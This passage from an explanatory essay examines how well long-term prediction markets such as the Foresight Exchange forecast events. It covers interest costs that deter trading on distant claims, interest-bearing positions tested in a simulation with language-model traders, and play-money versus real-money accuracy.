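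Three examples prove little. If the prices had been exactly right and the events independent, all three claims would still have turned out false about one time in ten (0.23 × 0.86 × 0.50). The poor score also depends heavily on one claim. Had physicists found the Higgs boson by 2005, the same prices would have looked impressive, with a mean score of 0.11.

Ladbrokes was much more doubtful about the Higgs than FX's players had been. *Taking a chance on physics* (Dumé, 2004) reports that in August 2004 the bookmaker offered six-to-one on a discovery by the end of the decade. A winning £1 bet at those odds returns £7, so it is worth making only if the chance is above one in seven, or 14%. That is far below FX's 77%, even though Ladbrokes allowed several more years. The comparison is a little unfair to FX, because Ladbrokes had three and a half years' more news to go on.

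### Why traders leave distant prices alone

Anyone who doubted the Higgs claim in 2001 had a good reason to bet against it, because a NO coupon cost 23 cents and would pay a dollar within about five years if the claim proved false. The moon base claim offered less reason to bet. Someone certain that there would be no base by 2025 could buy NO at 50 cents and collect a dollar 24 years later, a return of 2.9% a year. If she could earn 5% elsewhere, she would do better to invest there than to correct a price she knew was wrong.

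The same reasoning applies to less certain traders. Let *p* be the price of a YES coupon, so that NO costs 1 − *p*, and let *q* be the probability the trader assigns to the claim. Let *G* be the factor by which her stake would grow elsewhere before the deadline. At 5% a year for 20 years, *G* is 1.05²⁰, about 2.65. A bet is then worth making only if it returns, on average, at least 2.65 times the stake.

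A YES coupon costs *p* and pays *q* on average, so she buys it only if *q*/*p* is greater than *G*, or equivalently if *p* is below *q*/*G*. A NO coupon costs 1 − *p* and pays 1 − *q* on average, so she buys it only if *p* is above 1 − (1 − *q*)/*G*.

If she believes the chance is 10%, she buys YES below 0.10/2.65, or about 0.04. She buys NO when YES is above 1 − 0.90/2.65, or about 0.66. At any price in between she does nothing. The market could put the chance at 60%, six times her own estimate, and she would still have no reason to trade. The range widens quickly with the time to the deadline:

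| Years to the deadline | Buys YES below | Buys NO when YES is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.447 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.661 |

The range is 1 − 1/*G* wide whatever the trader believes, or 62 cents over 20 years. A trader who thinks the chance is 90% buys YES only below 0.34 and NO only when YES is above 0.96. At any price from 0.34 to 0.66, both she and the trader who thinks it is 10% would stay out. A price of 0.50 on a twenty-year claim is therefore compatible with nearly any opinion.

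A trader can sell before the deadline if the price moves her way, but other traders have to move it, and they face the same calculation until the deadline gets closer. The calculation shows which wrong prices can persist, but not where a price will settle. If the first people to post offers set them near their honest estimates, the price may be good from the start.

FX's players could not earn bank interest on their play money, but they could bet it on claims that settled sooner, and a good player could earn far more than 5% a year that way. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, reported that the best players on NewsFutures, another play-money site, had built up as much as 20,000 times their starting allowance in a little over two years. A player who cared about FX's rankings therefore had reason to avoid long-term claims. But a player who had more play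 money than ideas for other bets lost nothing by putting some of it on claims about 2025.

Long waits may also push prices towards 50%. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes a model by the economist Werner Antweiler in which this happens. When YES costs 20 cents, a trader who thinks the price is too low ties up 20 cents a coupon to buy YES, while one who thinks it is too high ties up 80 cents to buy NO. The YES buyer can earn a given return from a much smaller disagreement with the market, so more people buy YES and the price rises. Above 50 cents, NO is cheaper and the price of YES falls.

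Maresca also cites a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange. Prices there were fairly accurate near the deadline, but more than 100 days before it they were roughly 5 to 11 percentage points too close to 50%.

### Paying traders to wait

The Foresight Institute's S&P 500 fund was one way to deal with the problem. If coupons pay out in shares of such a fund, a winning coupon pays *G* dollars instead of one, where *G* is the value at settlement of a dollar invested in the fund. The trader compares an average return of *qG*/*p* on a YES coupon with the return of *G* from holding the fund herself. *G* cancels out, so she buys whenever *p* is below *q*, just as she would if the claim settled tomorrow.

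This works only for people who would otherwise have held something like the fund, but many of the Institute's supporters probably would have. It also suggests that lost investment returns were not the main reason for the 40-cent gap between bid and ask on the Institute's claim about uploading before 2030.

Two large real-money exchanges have recently adopted a similar remedy. Kalshi began paying interest on open bets in October 2024, and Polymarket did so in September 2025. When Maresca wrote, the rates were 3.25% and 4% a year respectively. Few long-term markets had settled since then, so Maresca tested the idea by simulation.

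In each of the 400 simulated markets, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each with $10,000 to invest, traded coupons on an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. Each trader saw a different random sample of 200 draws from that probability, enough to estimate it well. The event was either four days or two years away, and the market either paid interest or did not. Traders could also keep their money out of the market and earn a safe 8% over two years, or an expected 20% in a riskier investment.

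| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in coupons at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Final gap between bid and ask | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait drove most of the money out of the market but increased the error by only about 0.7 percentage points. Interest removed 83% of that increase. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about six points. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated how much long waits distort prices, partly because distant events really are more uncertain.

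That is encouraging for two-year claims, though the traders were language models and each had good private evidence about the true probability. It is less encouraging for twenty-year claims. At a safe return of 8% over two years, the range of prices at which a trader has no reason to trade is about 7 cents wide, compared with 62 cents in the twenty-year example. Traders on a claim about 2025 also had no evidence comparable to 200 draws. Another weakness over long periods is that the exchanges pay interest on the current value of a bet. A trader who puts $500 into coupons that then halve in price earns interest on only $250, even if she turns out to be right.

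### Were the odds too optimistic?

Hanson wrote on his web page about idea futures that the odds in play-money markets, including the Foresight Exchange, were "often too optimistic", though they did "pretty well considering". He thought a real-money market would do much better.

The three claims in NEC's press release fit the first part of this, since all three were hopeful and none came true in time. The pull towards 50% raises the price of unlikely events, so it could explain some of the optimism about the moon base. It cannot explain the optimism about the Higgs boson, because it would have lowered a price of 77%. FX's players must have overrated the chance of a quick discovery, or the doubters among them did not bother to bet.

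The Institute's own market is a small test of whether real money would have helped. Its traders bet on when someone would win the Feynman Grand Prize. Foresight Institute gave these odds:

| Someone wins the prize by | After the 1999 gathering | After trading in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15–18% | 25–30% |
| 2015 | 30–40% | 40–50% |
| 2020 | 60–65% | 65–75% |

At the 2000 gathering, one trader thought an award was pretty likely by 2010 and nearly certain by 2015, and bought every coupon on offer below 90 cents. Others quickly pushed the prices back down, but all three ended higher than they had been a year earlier.

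No announcement of an award has turned up, and the Institute is very unlikely to have kept one quiet, so all three claims almost certainly failed. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean squared error was 0.18 for the 1999 odds and 0.26 for the 2000 odds, so the extra trading made the forecasts worse. The three failures count as only one, because if nobody had won the prize by 2020, nobody had won it by 2010. The traders had also left about a 30% chance of no award by 2020, and events with a 30% chance happen often.

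Still, these people were betting their own dollars, and their stakes were held in a share fund while they waited, so neither play money nor lost interest explains the high odds. A more likely reason is that people who thought the Institute's hopes for nanotechnology far-fetched had little reason to become Senior Associates just to bet against them.

### Play money against real money

Evidence from short-term questions also counts against Hanson's expectation about real money. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared NewsFutures, a play-money site, with TradeSports, an Irish real-money betting exchange, on 208 American football games in autumn 2003, using the last price before noon on the day of each game. Favourites on NewsFutures had an average price of 65.6 and won 66.8% of the time. On TradeSports, they had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of the time. The average error was 0.436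 for play money and 0.439 for real money, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market 12th.

They suggested that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information. In a play-money game, however, players can get rich only by having been right before, so those who can move prices most tend to be good forecasters. This second effect was probably weaker on FX, because a player who collected $50 a week for five years would have $13,000 to bet without having been right about anything.

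Football is also unusually well suited to play-money markets. Newspapers and television cover every team, large betting markets already exist, and each game on NewsFutures attracted about 100 traders. FX's markets were often very thin, and newspapers don't regularly report on the prospects of events like a moon base. Someone who ran NewsFutures also co-wrote the study, though the comparison used public prices and a contest with fixed rules.

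The newest results support the same conclusion. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, examined 1,141 settled markets on Hypermind, a play-money site, from May 2014 to July 2026. Halfway through each market, Hypermind's prices differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi.

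Hypermind's mean squared error was 0.119, against 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi after an adjustment for subject matter. But the three sites had listed few identical questions, so Servan-Schreiber concluded only that their accuracy was in the same range. The company was reporting on itself, and it paid its best traders €72,000 in prizes over the period, so Hypermind is not purely a game. Players also get no more play money after their first allowance, so bad forecasters lose their influence.

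Hypermind's questions often run for months or years, so they are a better comparison for FX than football is. But about 70% of them concern elections and geopolitics, and only 4% concern science, technology or health. None of the settled questions can have run for much more than twelve years.
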